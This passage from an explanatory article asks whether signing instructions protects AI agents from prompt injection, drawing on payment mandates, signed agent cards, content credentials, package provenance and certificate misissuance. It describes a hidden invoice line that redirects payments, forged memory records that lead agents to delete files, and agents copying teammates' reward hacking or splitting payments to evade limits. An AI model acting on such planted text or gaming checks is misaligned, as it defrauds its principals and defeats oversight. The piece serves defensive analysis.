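4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential.
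5. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the cart it signed, and takes the payment.

If a planted instruction had made the agent swap one item for another, the wrong item would appear on the screen in step 3. The protection would then depend on the user noticing it.

The harder case is a purchase while the user is away. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a request for two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. Here the user signs "open" mandates in advance. These contain limits *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ and the agent's public key *pk*ₐ, and should expire as soon as the task allows. Once the agent finds tickets, its software signs a "closed" mandate *x* for that exact purchase and sends it along with the user's open mandate *O*. In outline, the verifier accepts the purchase only if

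Verify(*pk*ᵤ, *H*(*O*), σᵤ) ∧ Verify(*pk*ₐ, *H*(*x*), σₐ) ∧ *c*₁(*x*) ∧ … ∧ *c*ₖ(*x*),

where *pk*ᵤ is the user's public key and ∧ means "and". In words, the user signed the limits, the agent named in them signed the purchase, and the purchase satisfies every limit. (A recognised agent provider can also sign the open mandate in place of the user.)

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code for all of these checks. So if a hostile web page takes over the model, the agent still can't spend $1,001. As with authenticated prompts, most of the protection comes from the policy.

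It covers only what someone has turned into a limit. The limits in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* include permitted merchants and line items. Developers can add new kinds, but they have to supply an exact procedure for checking each one, and there is no obvious way to check "close to the main stage". If text on a ticket site persuades the agent to buy two bad seats for $990, every signature still verifies and the purchase stays within every limit. A merchant that finds the request too vague can bring the user back to confirm, but it has little reason to do so if it wants to sell bad seats.

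The agent also drafts the mandate, based on its conversation with the user. Only the user's approval on the trusted surface ties the signed limits to what the user meant.

Another weak point is that AP2 relies on the shopping agent to prevent double spending, although this is the one participant it already assumes may be hostile. The agent must not present an open mandate again until it has a signed receipt showing that the first attempt failed. Without this rule, it could buy tickets from two merchants under one permission. To catch a hijacked agent that breaks the rule, the credential provider would presumably have to keep its own record of used mandates.

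Mastercard developed a related scheme, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that coordinates permission and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it afterwards. Verifiable Intent ties the customer to a cryptographic key, records the limits and the rules for delegation, and shows each party only the part it needs. The bank that issued the card can then check what the customer approved without relying on the merchant's logs.

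A mandate is the closest thing here to a signed instruction, since a person signs a statement of what they want done. But the merchant and the credential provider check the signature to confirm the user's permission, while the agent still gets its instructions through unsigned chat. This might work better for the invoice agent. If the manager signed a mandate that allowed payments only to the supplier, a payment to the attacker should fail even if the agent acted on the white line. However, AP2's first version focuses on card payments, and real-time bank transfers are planned for later, so an accounts department that pays by transfer would have to wait.

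Google and Mastercard have given both schemes to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. According to AP2's website, two of the alliance's working groups will handle further standardisation. In July 2026, *AP2*, a page of technical notes by the website-testing company Lumar, listed adoption as "early pilots" and the trend as flat. Loosemore thinks payments show that signed permissions can work, but doesn't know whether the approach will carry over to benefits, health or housing. That caution seems right, because a price limit is easy to write down and check, whereas an instruction like "appeal against my parking fine" gives a verifier very little to test.

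### Signed agent cards

Agents also pass work to other agents. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes a card, a structured file that lists where to reach it, what it can do and how callers must log in. A calling agent fetches the card before it has any other reason to trust the agent behind it. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, explains that someone who substitutes a false card can send the caller's work to a different server, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent doesn't have.

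The publisher can prevent this by signing the card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 0.3 of A2A introduced a field for signatures, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to make and check them. The software puts the card into canonical form and signs the result.

Implementations have disagreed even when the steps are specified exactly. The signer and verifier are both supposed to drop any field that holds its default value before computing the canonical form. One independent implementation kept some of those fields, so it rejected genuine cards that other software, including Google's own Python library, had signed correctly.

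Both signing and checking are optional in AG2's toolkit. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that under A2A, publishers may sign their cards, clients should verify any signature they find, and operators decide which signers to accept. A client that checks only signed cards would accept a false card that an attacker left unsigned.

A signed card authenticates one agent's description of itself to another agent. Unlike with a signed web request, the calling agent's software puts the card's text into the model's context. The Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to treat that text as untrusted input. A signature doesn't change this, because a genuine publisher's card would pass verification even if it said "send all invoices here before paying them".

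### How a content credential works

Content credentials come nearer to the invoice agent's problem, because they sign the document it reads. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, maintains the format. Take a camera that signs its photographs:

1. **Assertions.** The camera writes separate statements about the picture, such as the camera model, the time and the fact that a camera created it. Each statement is an assertion.
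2. **Binding.** One assertion contains a hash of the file, *a*₁ = *H*(file without the credential). The hash leaves out the bytes where the credential will sit, because a credential can't contain a hash of itself.
3. **Claim.** The camera's software gathers the hashes of all the assertions into a single list, *c* = ⟨*H*(*a*₁), …, *H*(*a*ₙ)⟩, along with the name of the software that made it.
4. **Signature.** The camera signs the claim, σ = Sign(*sk*, *c*), and attaches its certificate. Changing any assertion would change a hash in the claim, so this one signature protects them all.
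5. **Embedding.** The software stores the assertions, claim and signature together in the file, as a manifest. If someone later crops the picture in a program that supports the format, that program adds a second manifest that refers to the first.

A checking program verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares the file with *a*₁. It then checks whether the certificate traces back to a certificate authority on C2PA's trust list. If it doesn't, the program can report that the credential is intact but its signer is unrecognised.

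### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign photographs in this way, and told customers that they could now prove a photo came from a Nikon camera. Eight days later Nikon confirmed a fault, and the next day it suspended the service.

Adam Horshack, a photographer, found that he could get the Nikon Z6III to sign images it hadn't taken by using its multiple-exposure mode, which blends several shots into one. He copied an image file from a camera without the signing function onto the memory card and blended it with a neutral frame, such as a black one. The Z6III signed the result as its own. As heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out, he didn't have to crack any cryptography. He then converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner into Nikon's raw format, and the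 camera signed that too.

These signatures passed every test a verifier could run. The right camera had made them with the right key, and nobody had altered the files since. But the camera had not taken the pictures. It signed them as its own because its signing code accepted whatever the multiple-exposure function passed to it. Agent software that signs whatever the model produces has the same weakness.

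About two weeks after the suspension, Nikon emailed registered users to say it would invalidate every certificate loaded onto a camera since the launch. A certificate covers all the pictures its camera signs, so genuine photographs lost their proof of origin along with the false ones. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* reproduces the email.

The false pictures kept passing anyway, for two reasons described in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). First, cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, confirms that an unconnected camera still displays a revoked certificate as valid. Second, the checking tools could look up whether a certificate had been revoked, but didn't by default. When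 Horshack switched that check on, his pictures failed, as they should. He asked the maintainers of c2patool, an open-source checker, to make it the default, which Nikon had no power to do. heise's *Photo news* also reported that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images.

The service was still off on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). By then it had been off for almost a year, after running for nine days. The false images in these reports were Horshack's own demonstrations, and one camera model isn't enough to estimate a failure rate. Still, one customer got a false image signed in about a week, and the manufacturer couldn't fully undo the damage alone.

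Other manufacturers have tried to check the scene as well as the file. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, on offer in December 2026, also tests whether the camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject or a flat picture on a screen. Without this test, someone could photograph a fake image on a screen with an uncompromised camera and get a valid signature.

### Credentials that go missing

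A credential can also be lost or stop matching its picture without any attack. Social platforms and messaging apps commonly resize and recompress uploaded pictures. If the old credential stays in the new file, its hash no longer matches. More often, the platform's software writes a new file without the credential. Taking a screenshot also leaves the credential out. How often credentials survive depends on the platform, the file type and the route a picture takes, and platforms change their processing, so a single percentage would be hard to defend.

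One remedy is an invisible watermark in the picture. C2PA allows a watermark to point to a copy of the credential stored elsewhere, so a checker can find it again. heise reports that Nikon and the news agency Agence France-Presse have been working since at least January 2024 on a watermark that would let people verify a picture's origin after its metadata is gone.

Business documents go through similar processing. A mail filter may rebuild an attachment to remove hidden code, and an employee may print an invoice to a new PDF before forwarding it. Either step could remove the supplier's credential from a genuine invoice.

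### Could a credential mark a document as an instruction?

In principle, C2PA could mark which documents contain instructions for an agent, because the format lets organisations define their own assertions. The manager's software could create a document, add an assertion such as "this contains a payment order for the accounts agent" and sign the claim. Software in front of the agent could look for that assertion and treat every other document as material to read.

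But C2PA designed the credential only to show that information about a file's history belongs to that file, is correctly formed and is unaltered. The specification doesn't establish whether the information is true or define what a reader should do about it. An "instruction" assertion would affect only software that the company wrote or configured to act on it.

The trust list doesn't fit either. It helps a checker recognise cameras and editing programs from approved makers, but the invoice agent needs to check whether the signer is a manager who may order payments. The company could substitute its own trust list, with one certificate for each manager. It would then have built its own certificate system, and an ordinary signed message would do the same job with fewer parts.

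A PDF can carry a content credential, but the model usually receives only the words extracted from it, so other software has to check the credential before extraction and pass on the result separately. Recent versions of the C2PA specification also support plain text, by encoding the manifest as a string of invisible Unicode characters. Attackers also use invisible characters, to hide instructions from human readers, so cautious agent software deletes them. It would delete the credential too unless it checked the credential first.

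Content credentials might be more useful for the invoice itself. If the supplier's accounting program signed every PDF, the agent's software could hold any invoice that had no credential, or one from an unfamiliar program, and ask an employee to look at it. This would catch some forged invoices, but also delay some genuine ones whose credentials a mail filter had removed.

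## What a valid signature does not prove

The main objection to signing instructions grants that the cryptography works perfectly. It goes as follows:

1. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a text, and that nobody has changed it since.
2. An honest tool signs text because it retrieved that text, and an honest agent signs text because its model wrote it. Neither has to know whether the text is safe to obey.
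3. Attackers can plant text where tools will retrieve it, and can influence what an agent writes by getting it to read that text.
4. So an agent that acts on anything with a valid signature will sometimes act for an attacker.

If an agent treats a valid signature as enough reason to act, an attacker can exploit it without a stolen key or a fraudulently obtained certificate. A stricter rule would avoid this problem but make the agent somewhat less useful.

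### The invoice, signed twice

Suppose the supplier's invoice arrives by email, and the company's mail server signs every attachment it passes to the agent. The signature on the PDF correctly shows that the file came from the accounts mailbox and reached the agent unchanged, but it also covers the white line, which is part of the file. The same would happen with a ticket system or a search tool, because anyone can open a ticket or publish a web page, and a tool working as intended would sign an attacker's text along with the rest.

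In terms of probability, let *h* mean that an attachment contains a hostile instruction and *v* that its signature verifies. By Bayes' rule,

P(*h* | *v*) = P(*v* | *h*) P(*h*) / [P(*v* | *h*) P(*h*) + P(*v* | not *h*) P(not *h*)].

For a server that signs everything, P(*v* | *h*) and P(*v* | not *h*) are both 1, so the right-hand side reduces to P(*h*). If one invoice in 1,000 contains a planted line, then one validly signed invoice in 1,000 does too. If the server scanned attachments and refused to sign suspicious ones, its signature would be some evidence about the contents, but only as good as the scan, and attackers can reword their text until it passes.

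Now suppose the company splits the work between two agents. The invoice agent reads documents, and a payment agent moves money on the invoice agent's signed orders. Because of the white line, the invoice agent's model writes an order to pay $4,200 for invoice 4471 into the attacker's account. The agent's software signs this order, as it does every order. The payment agent confirms that the order came from the invoice agent, which is allowed to order payments of that size, and sends the money.

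The payment agent had less chance of noticing the fraud than the invoice agent did. The invoice agent saw the PDF itself, perhaps labelled as a tool output. The payment agent saw only a short, well-formed order from another agent, with no trace of the white line. The misled invoice agent had turned untrusted data into a trusted instruction. Policies that can only become narrower along the chain would limit the damage, but they may still allow the attacker's payment.

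### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Software projects have run into the same problem. When a project publishes a package, its build system can attach a provenance attestation, a signed record of the source repository, build machine and workflow that produced the package. A workflow is a script that the code-hosting site GitHub runs automatically. Anyone who installs the package can check that it came from the project.

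The best-documented recent case involves TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages that developers download millions of times a week. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of GitHub's security advisory. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the main standard for provenance, describes three steps:

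1. The attacker copied TanStack's repository and opened a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the original. One of TanStack's workflows ran the proposed code with the privileges of the real repository.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the files. They read a temporary login token from the build machine's memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

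The attestations on the TanStack packages passed verification. They accurately recorded that the release workflow on the main branch of TanStack's repository had built the packages on GitHub's build machine. A customer who required the expected builder would have seen the check pass. But the attestations didn't establish that the code that ran was the code TanStack's developers meant to run.

Both workflow runs produced packages despite ending in failure, a warning sign that standard verification tools don't check for. Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, credits the company's own AI package analyser with detecting the attack.

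The malware also spread by itself. It collected passwords and keys from each machine that installed it, looked up other packages the victim maintained, and republished them with the malware inside. SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages. Like the misled invoice agent, each victim passed the attack on under a genuine identity.

Kurmi and others reported that the packages carried attestations at Level 3 of SLSA's standard. SLSA says npm, the registry that distributes the packages, reaches only Level 2, which requires authenticated provenance from a hosted build service. Level 3 also requires that one build can't tamper with another's cache or reach the signing secrets, and SLSA argues that this would have stopped the attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but the correction looks right, because the attack depended on both tampering with another build's cache and reaching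 the signing secrets.

Isolation of this kind would help an agent much less. At Level 3, outside material can influence a build only through inputs declared in advance. For the invoice agent, the PDF is a declared input, and the agent has to read it to do its job. The attacker also does not have to steal a token, because the agent's software signs the fraudulent order as part of its normal work.

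There have been other cases like TanStack. On 1 June 2026, someone used a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account to publish malicious versions of at least 32 of the company's packages. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that their provenance was valid and accurate, because Red Hat's pipeline had built them. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* explains that npm restricted publishing to a particular repository and workflow filename, but not to a particular branch. The attacker could therefore create a new branch, rewrite the workflow there under its old name and publish from it. In December 2024, attackers had compromised Ultralytics, a project on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Socket reports that some of the malicious packages in that attack also had valid attestations.

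### Leaving the judgement to the model

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested whether a model can weigh its sources and decide whether to obey a text when a signature can't settle it. Leong used agents with a stored memory and a tool that deletes files. The memory held a genuine record that told the agent to preserve a project folder, and a forged record that claimed some kind of authority and told the agent to delete files. The files were harmless and the deletion was simulated, so the test measured whether the model sent the delete command.

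The study appeared in August 2026, and Leong withdrew its main interpretations in a revision that October. The original had scored GPT-4.1-mini as recognising the forgery in 98.7% of trials and deleting the files in 99.3%, which suggested that it deleted files despite recognising the forgery. But the scoring software searched for phrases such as "fabricated", so it also counted sentences saying there was no sign of fabrication. GPT-4.1-mini had accepted the claim as true. In a repeat with 150 trials, there was no case in which two independent model judges agreed that it had called the claim false.

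In the broadest test, Leong tried 50 differently worded forgeries on 29 models. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) was permissive, meaning that it told the agent to consult its memory and didn't forbid deletion. The share of trials in which models obeyed depends heavily on what counts as obeying:

| What counts as obeying | Average over 29 models | Models above 5% |
|---|---|---|
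| A delete command that names the protected folder | 1.21% | 4 |
| A delete command that covers the protected folder, including one aimed at the folder above it | 12.9% | 13 |
| Any delete command | 20.2% | 16 |

Leong's narrowest rule is misleading here because, under it, an agent that deletes the whole workspace counts as having left the project alone. Leong fixed that rule before collecting the data and added the others afterwards, which is normally a reason to prefer it, but the 12.9% figure is closer to what an owner of the files would care about.

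A separate test used a restrictive system prompt, which gave the agent read-only access and explicitly prohibited deletion. Across fifteen models, the agent sent a delete command in 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76%). GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of those, and twelve models never sent one. The stricter prompt cannot be credited with all of the improvement, because the forgeries, the models and the message layout also changed. A closer comparison used one fixed forgery on OpenAI's o4-mini. It worked in 96% of trials under the permissive prompt and 40.5% under the restrictive one, although the user's request also differed.

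Newer models generally did better, but some of them were reacting to tone. GPT-5.5 never obeyed a record with a loud "SYSTEM-ROOT" header. When Leong replaced the header with a calm note that routine maintenance required clearing temporary files, GPT-5.5 obeyed in 84% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three of four rewordings but obeyed in 69.3% of trials when the deletion was the third item on a dull list of tasks. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a text's role largely by its style. Other models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, resisted every rewording Leong tried, but an operator can't assume that the next attacker will use the same wordings.

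Leong then added signatures in the form of HMAC tags. Software outside the model rejected all 750 records that Leong had forged, altered, replayed or left unsigned. Leong also tested hostile records with valid tags, as if an honest tool had signed an attacker's text. A gate in front of the delete tool required a token, a separate permission issued before the model read anything. When no token had been issued, the models tried to delete files in 105 of 150 trials, and the gate blocked every attempt.

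When the agent held a token for one folder and the hostile record named a file in that folder, the deletion went through in 31 of 42 trials, and the count rose to 36 in a repeat that allowed longer responses. The signature and the token were both valid, and the gate could not distinguish a deletion the owner wanted from one the attacker had suggested. The token did limit the damage, since the gate stopped all 83 attempts when hostile records pointed outside the folder.

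### What identity checks added

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, added security checks one layer at a time to see what each contributed. They generated 2,000 artificial tool requests, of which 1,093 were attacks of eight kinds. In the full system, a request *x* goes ahead only if

*A*(*x*) ∧ *P*(*x*) ∧ *V*(*x*) ∧ (*R*(*x*) ≤ 75).

*A* is a check on the signed credential that identifies the requester, and *P* is a set of fixed policy rules. *V* checks an authenticated report of which code the machine is running, and *R* is a risk score from 0 to 100. The results on the main set of requests were:

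| Checks in place | Attacks blocked, of 1,093 | Legitimate requests refused, of 555 |
|---|---|---|
| Each role may use only certain tools and data | 737 | 0 |
| As above, and no access to another customer's data | 790 | 0 |
| As above, with further policy rules and the risk score | 815 | 26 |
| As above, with signed credentials | 823 | 26 |

In the main set of requests, checking signed credentials caught eight more attacks, raising the total from 815 to 823, a gain of 0.7 percentage points. All eight requests satisfied every policy rule but carried credentials that were forged or copied from another request. The average gain over ten sets of requests was 0.8 points. Checking the machine's report instead of the credential, or checking both, also brought the total to 823.

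The 0.8-point difference is a poor measure of the value of signatures. Ali and colleagues chose how many attacks of each kind to include, and only 101 of the 1,093 involved bad credentials. The policy layer had already stopped 93 of those for other reasons, such as asking for a forbidden tool. The credential check never ran without the policy layer, so the study doesn't show how well the check would work by itself. The study also doesn't measure isolation, because the prototype only simulated a separate environment.

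Of 206 prompt injection attacks, 96 succeeded without the credential check, and the same 96 succeeded with it. The check made no difference because a misled agent makes its request with its own, genuine credential, so the result would probably hold for any mix of injection attacks.

### Genuine peers that cheat

Agents can also lead one another to misbehave with no attacker involved. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the test, or it could break the instructions by writing code designed to pass the test.

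When agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's submission and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw only honest work in the record, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted.

Every entry in that record came from a real teammate, so if the agents had signed their work, every signature would have verified. The "accepted" label was also authentic. In an accounts department, a payment agent might split an $18,000 invoice into two $9,000 payments to stay under a $10,000 approval limit. If the shared log records both payments as successful, other agents may learn from a genuine entry to split invoices the same way.

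Catching cheats afterwards only partly helped. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. The source's identity seems to have mattered less than what the agents saw. Showing agents working alone a working cheat as an anonymous snippet raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing the snippet to an accepted teammate made no difference.

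The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a broken test, where a cheat also shows an agent that sees it how to get past an obstacle, so payment agents might copy each other less. Even so, a company that lets its agents trust any message with a fellow agent's valid signature is assuming good behavior for which the signature is no evidence.

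### What signing still does

Despite the objection, signatures still stop forgery and alteration, such as the relay's change from 4471 to 4417. Leong's 750 rejections tested whether the software worked correctly, since a sound check rejects a bad tag by design. They don't show how the system would hold up against an attacker who looked for bugs. Leong's own testing found a bug that made the software accept a record dated ten minutes in the future, because it calculated a negative age and treated the record as fresh. Exploiting the bug required a valid key, and the fix was simple.

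Signatures also support accountability. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) says that much went right in the Ultralytics case despite the attack's success, "especially the ability to audit the attack". After the money had gone, a company whose agents signed every message could trace the fraudulent payment from the payment agent back to the invoice agent, and from there to the PDF. It would learn which agent had turned the white line into an order and which earlier orders to recheck. Public-key signatures serve this purpose better than Leong's tags, because anyone who holds the shared secret needed to check a tag can also make one.

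### Letting only signed instructions authorise actions

To stop an injected instruction beforehand, the company needs software outside the model that treats some signed text as permission and everything else as data. Write π(*s*) for the set of actions that a signed instruction *s* permits. The software then lets the agent take an action *a* only if there is an *s* for which

Verify(*pk*ᵤ, *H*(*s*), σ) ∧ *a* ∈ π(*s*),

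where *pk*ᵤ belongs to a person entitled to give the order. The mail server's signature on the PDF can still show where the file came from, but it adds nothing to π. The invoice agent's signature on a payment order adds nothing either. The payment agent's software would ask for the manager's instruction and check the order against it. Both of the honest signatures that let the fraud through would stop counting as permission.

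This only works if somebody can say what π contains. "Pay invoice 4471" doesn't include a bank account. If the software lets the agent take the account from the PDF, the attacker gets paid under a validly signed instruction. If the manager has to type and sign the account number, the rule is safe against the white line, but the agent saves the manager very little work. A middle option is for the software to take the number from a supplier directory that the agent can't edit. That protects payments to known accounts but blocks payments to any supplier who has just changed banks.

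Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, make a related point about login tokens, which don't show that the user's request supports a particular action. In their design, the model has to state what it expects a tool call to do, in fixed fields such as the amount and the destination. A server compares these claims with its own record of what the user asked for. For an amount, it requires

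*b*(*x*) ≤ *b*(*e*) ≤ *b*(*C*),

where *b*(*x*) is the amount in the actual call, *b*(*e*) the amount the model declared and *b*(*C*) the most that the user's request allows. A contradiction blocks the call, and missing or uncertain information sends it to a person for review. The model's explanation can make the outcome stricter but never looser, so a persuasive lie gains the attacker nothing. In 136 test scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, the server let through none of the 96 that contained a clear contradiction. The design assumes that the server's record of the request is correct, which is the same difficulty as deciding what π contains.

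### The cost in usefulness

Ali and colleagues give a rough estimate of the downsides of such a rule. They built a gateway for AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks paired with injection attacks. The gateway allowed an action with outside effects only if its destination, such as an email address or bank account, appeared in the user's request or in the organisation's own directory. Riskier actions, such as deleting a file, also needed a matching word in the request. Like the rule, the gateway distinguished what the user had asked for from what the agent had read, though it didn't check signatures on the requests.

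The rule blocked 523 of 588 attacks that required such an action, or 88.9%, and allowed every step of 91 of the 97 legitimate tasks. Five of the six tasks it broke asked the agent to invite someone whose email address was on a web page. The user wanted the agent to act on what it read there, which the rule forbade. The rule would also block a payment to a new supplier whose bank details appear only on the invoice.

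The figure of only 6 tasks lost in 97 comes from replaying the correct steps for each task through the gateway. It doesn't measure whether a live agent would finish the other 91, or what the agent would do after a refusal. AgentDojo's users also tend to say explicitly what they want. A vaguer instruction, such as "deal with the tickets in my queue", names no destinations, so nearly everything useful the agent might do would depend on unsigned text.

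In Leong's tests, the effect on legitimate work varied widely. In one test, blocking by source cut successful attacks from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate request for a sensitive action that came from a user or a tool. In the sandbox, where the owner had approved a deletion and the system had issued a token in advance, agents completed at least one approved deletion in 144 of 150 trials once they had room for longer responses. The rule therefore interferes little with work that somebody can specify beforehand, like paying known suppliers, but a lot with work where the agent has to find out what needs doing.

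Some attacks get through even then. One of those the AgentDojo gateway missed had the agent send a phishing link to a real colleague. The colleague was in the directory, and the gateway didn't check the content of messages.

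## Giving keys to the right parties, and catching wrong certificates

A rule that payments need the manager's signed instruction works only if the agent's software has the right public key for the manager. If the IT department mistakenly certifies an attacker's key under the manager's name, every order the attacker signs will verify. Issuing a certificate to the wrong party, or in breach of the issuing rules, is called misissuance. Web CAs have a long public record of it, even though their job is easier than the IT department's would be, because they mostly check one simple fact.

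### Checking control of a domain

Suppose the supplier wants a certificate for its website, supplier.example. The process is usually automatic:

1. The supplier's server makes a key pair and sends the CA the public key and the domain name.
2. The CA sends back a random value.
3. The server puts this value somewhere that only the domain's operator should be able to write, such as a DNS record or an agreed address on the website.
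4. The CA looks for the value from several places on the internet, and goes ahead only if enough of them find it.
5. The CA's software runs a linter, a program that checks a draft certificate against the rules on format and content.
6. The CA submits a near-final version to public logs, then signs the finished certificate and delivers it.

This establishes that the applicant controlled the name at that moment. It doesn't establish who the applicant is.

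An attacker who can divert internet traffic near the CA could answer the lookup in the supplier's place. Step 4 uses several viewpoints because diverting traffic to all of them at once is much harder. But a more complicated check is easier to get wrong. In April 2026, SSL.com had to revoke and replace many certificates because a vendor's component had run the multi-viewpoint check in a way that broke the rules. According to SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026), the values had matched, and there was no sign that anyone had obtained a certificate wrongly.

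Where the random value goes also matters. *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), a report on Mozilla's public incident tracker, describes a flaw in the DNS checks of the certificate authority DigiCert, which had accepted random values in names that didn't start with an underscore. Some services let any customer create names under a shared domain, but not names with a leading underscore. Because DigiCert didn't require the underscore, such a customer might have passed for the owner of the whole domain.

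Sometimes the check doesn't run. In a case reported on Mozilla Bugzilla, a CA changed the format in which its programs passed names to one another. The validation code then skipped IP addresses, but they stayed in the request and ended up in certificates. The CA's tests covered unapproved domain names but not unapproved addresses. The linter couldn't catch the error either, because it can't detect whether anyone has verified an address.

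CAs have also left the check to others. In 2011, according to SSLMate, Comodo relied on resellers to confirm domain control. An attacker broke into several resellers and obtained certificates for Google, Yahoo and Skype addresses.

A domain's owner can publish a CAA record in DNS that lists which CAs may issue certificates for the domain. The record works only if the CA reads and obeys it. Some records are also loose, such as those Cloudflare manages for its customers, which NVD's *CVE-2026-14440* (2026) describes as "permissive by design".

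### Checking who a publisher is

A code-signing certificate names a software publisher, so the CA has to check a company rather than a domain. The CA typically looks the company up in an official register, gets its phone number from an independent source and calls to confirm that the applicant works there and may order the certificate. This takes longer than a DNS lookup and relies more on human judgement. Even when the check succeeds, the certificate identifies only the publisher and not any particular program, according to the CA/Browser Forum's industry rules.

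Some web certificates also name an organisation, and checks on its identity can go wrong. In another case on Mozilla Bugzilla, a tester obtained a certificate that combined a domain he controlled with the name of a French company he had no connection to. In another report, *DigiCert*, wthayer listed certificates that gave the organisation's location as "Some-State". That is the default text in a common program for requesting certificates, so evidently nobody had checked the field.

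A correct check can also mislead people. Ryan Hurst, who writes the certificate blog Unmitigated Risk (2025), gives the example of Stripe, the payments company. Someone registered a second company called Stripe in another US state and got a genuine certificate in that name. An agent that relied on the certificate to pay "Stripe" could pay the wrong company.

### Certificates collected through a support chat

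In April 2026 an attacker got code-signing certificates from DigiCert without defeating any of these checks. *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026) goes through DigiCert's incident report step by step.

On 2 April the attacker opened a support chat, posed as a customer and sent a ZIP file that supposedly held a screenshot. Inside was a Windows screensaver file, which runs like any other program. Security software blocked four attempts, but the fifth infected a support analyst's computer. DigiCert found the infection the next day and concluded that it had contained the incident. It had missed a second analyst's computer, infected in the same way, because the monitoring software wasn't installed there. (SecurityWeek reports instead that the security software on that computer malfunctioned.)

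Analysts could enter customers' accounts through what DigiCert called "a limited function" (quoted in Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file*). This function displayed the initialization codes for certificates that customers had ordered but not yet collected. Anyone with a code for an approved order could collect the certificate. The attacker collected 27 certificates, all of the extended validation (EV) type, which requires the strictest identity checks.

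DigiCert had approved orders from genuine customers and then released certificates in their names to someone else. From 5 April, outsiders reported misuse of DigiCert certificates, but support staff at first treated the reports as ordinary abuse complaints. DigiCert reopened the investigation on 14 April and then found the second computer, after an outside researcher's tip about signed malware.

DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, each within 24 hours of identifying it. It attributed 27 of them to the attacker, who might also have seen the codes for the other 33. NewMaxx says all 27 were used to sign malware, but outside reports linked only 11 to malware, and DigiCert's internal investigation identified the other 16. SANS quotes DigiCert as saying the attacker used "few" of the certificates to sign malware.

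One well-documented incident isn't enough to estimate what share of signed malware depends on mistakes by CAs. Attackers can also steal a publisher's private key, set up a shell company or impersonate a real one, and the signature on the malware looks the same in each case.

### DigiNotar and the public logs

Until the 2010s, outsiders had no systematic way to see which certificates a CA had issued. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, created 531 certificates, including some for Google, and used them to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust* puts the number of affected addresses there at about 300,000. Browsers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company collapsed.

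The attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public, append-only logs. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends the logs a version with the same names, public key and dates. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the entry, and the CA puts the timestamps in the certificate. Many browsers reject certificates without timestamps from at least two logs.

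A log's operator can't quietly remove an entry, because the operator regularly signs one hash that depends on all of them. For four entries *e*₁ to *e*₄, this is roughly

*r* = *H*( *H*(*H*(*e*₁) ‖ *H*(*e*₂)) ‖ *H*(*H*(*e*₃) ‖ *H*(*e*₄)) ).

Changing any entry changes *r*. To confirm that *e*₃ is in the log, a checker needs only *H*(*e*₄) and the combined hash of the first two entries. The number of hashes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so checking one entry in a log of a billion takes about 30 hashes.

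The logs accept wrong certificates as well as right ones. Only the domain's owner reliably knows which certificates it asked for, so someone has to search the logs on the owner's behalf and react to anything unexpected. Until they do, an attacker can use a wrong certificate. Several companies offer this monitoring as a service, and anyone can search the logs on the website crt.sh.

Logging also adds a step that a CA can get wrong. In December 2025, agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* reported that 16 CAs had mishandled a routine changeover between logs. Some or all major browsers rejected the resulting certificates, although the operators of the affected sites had done nothing wrong.

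### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

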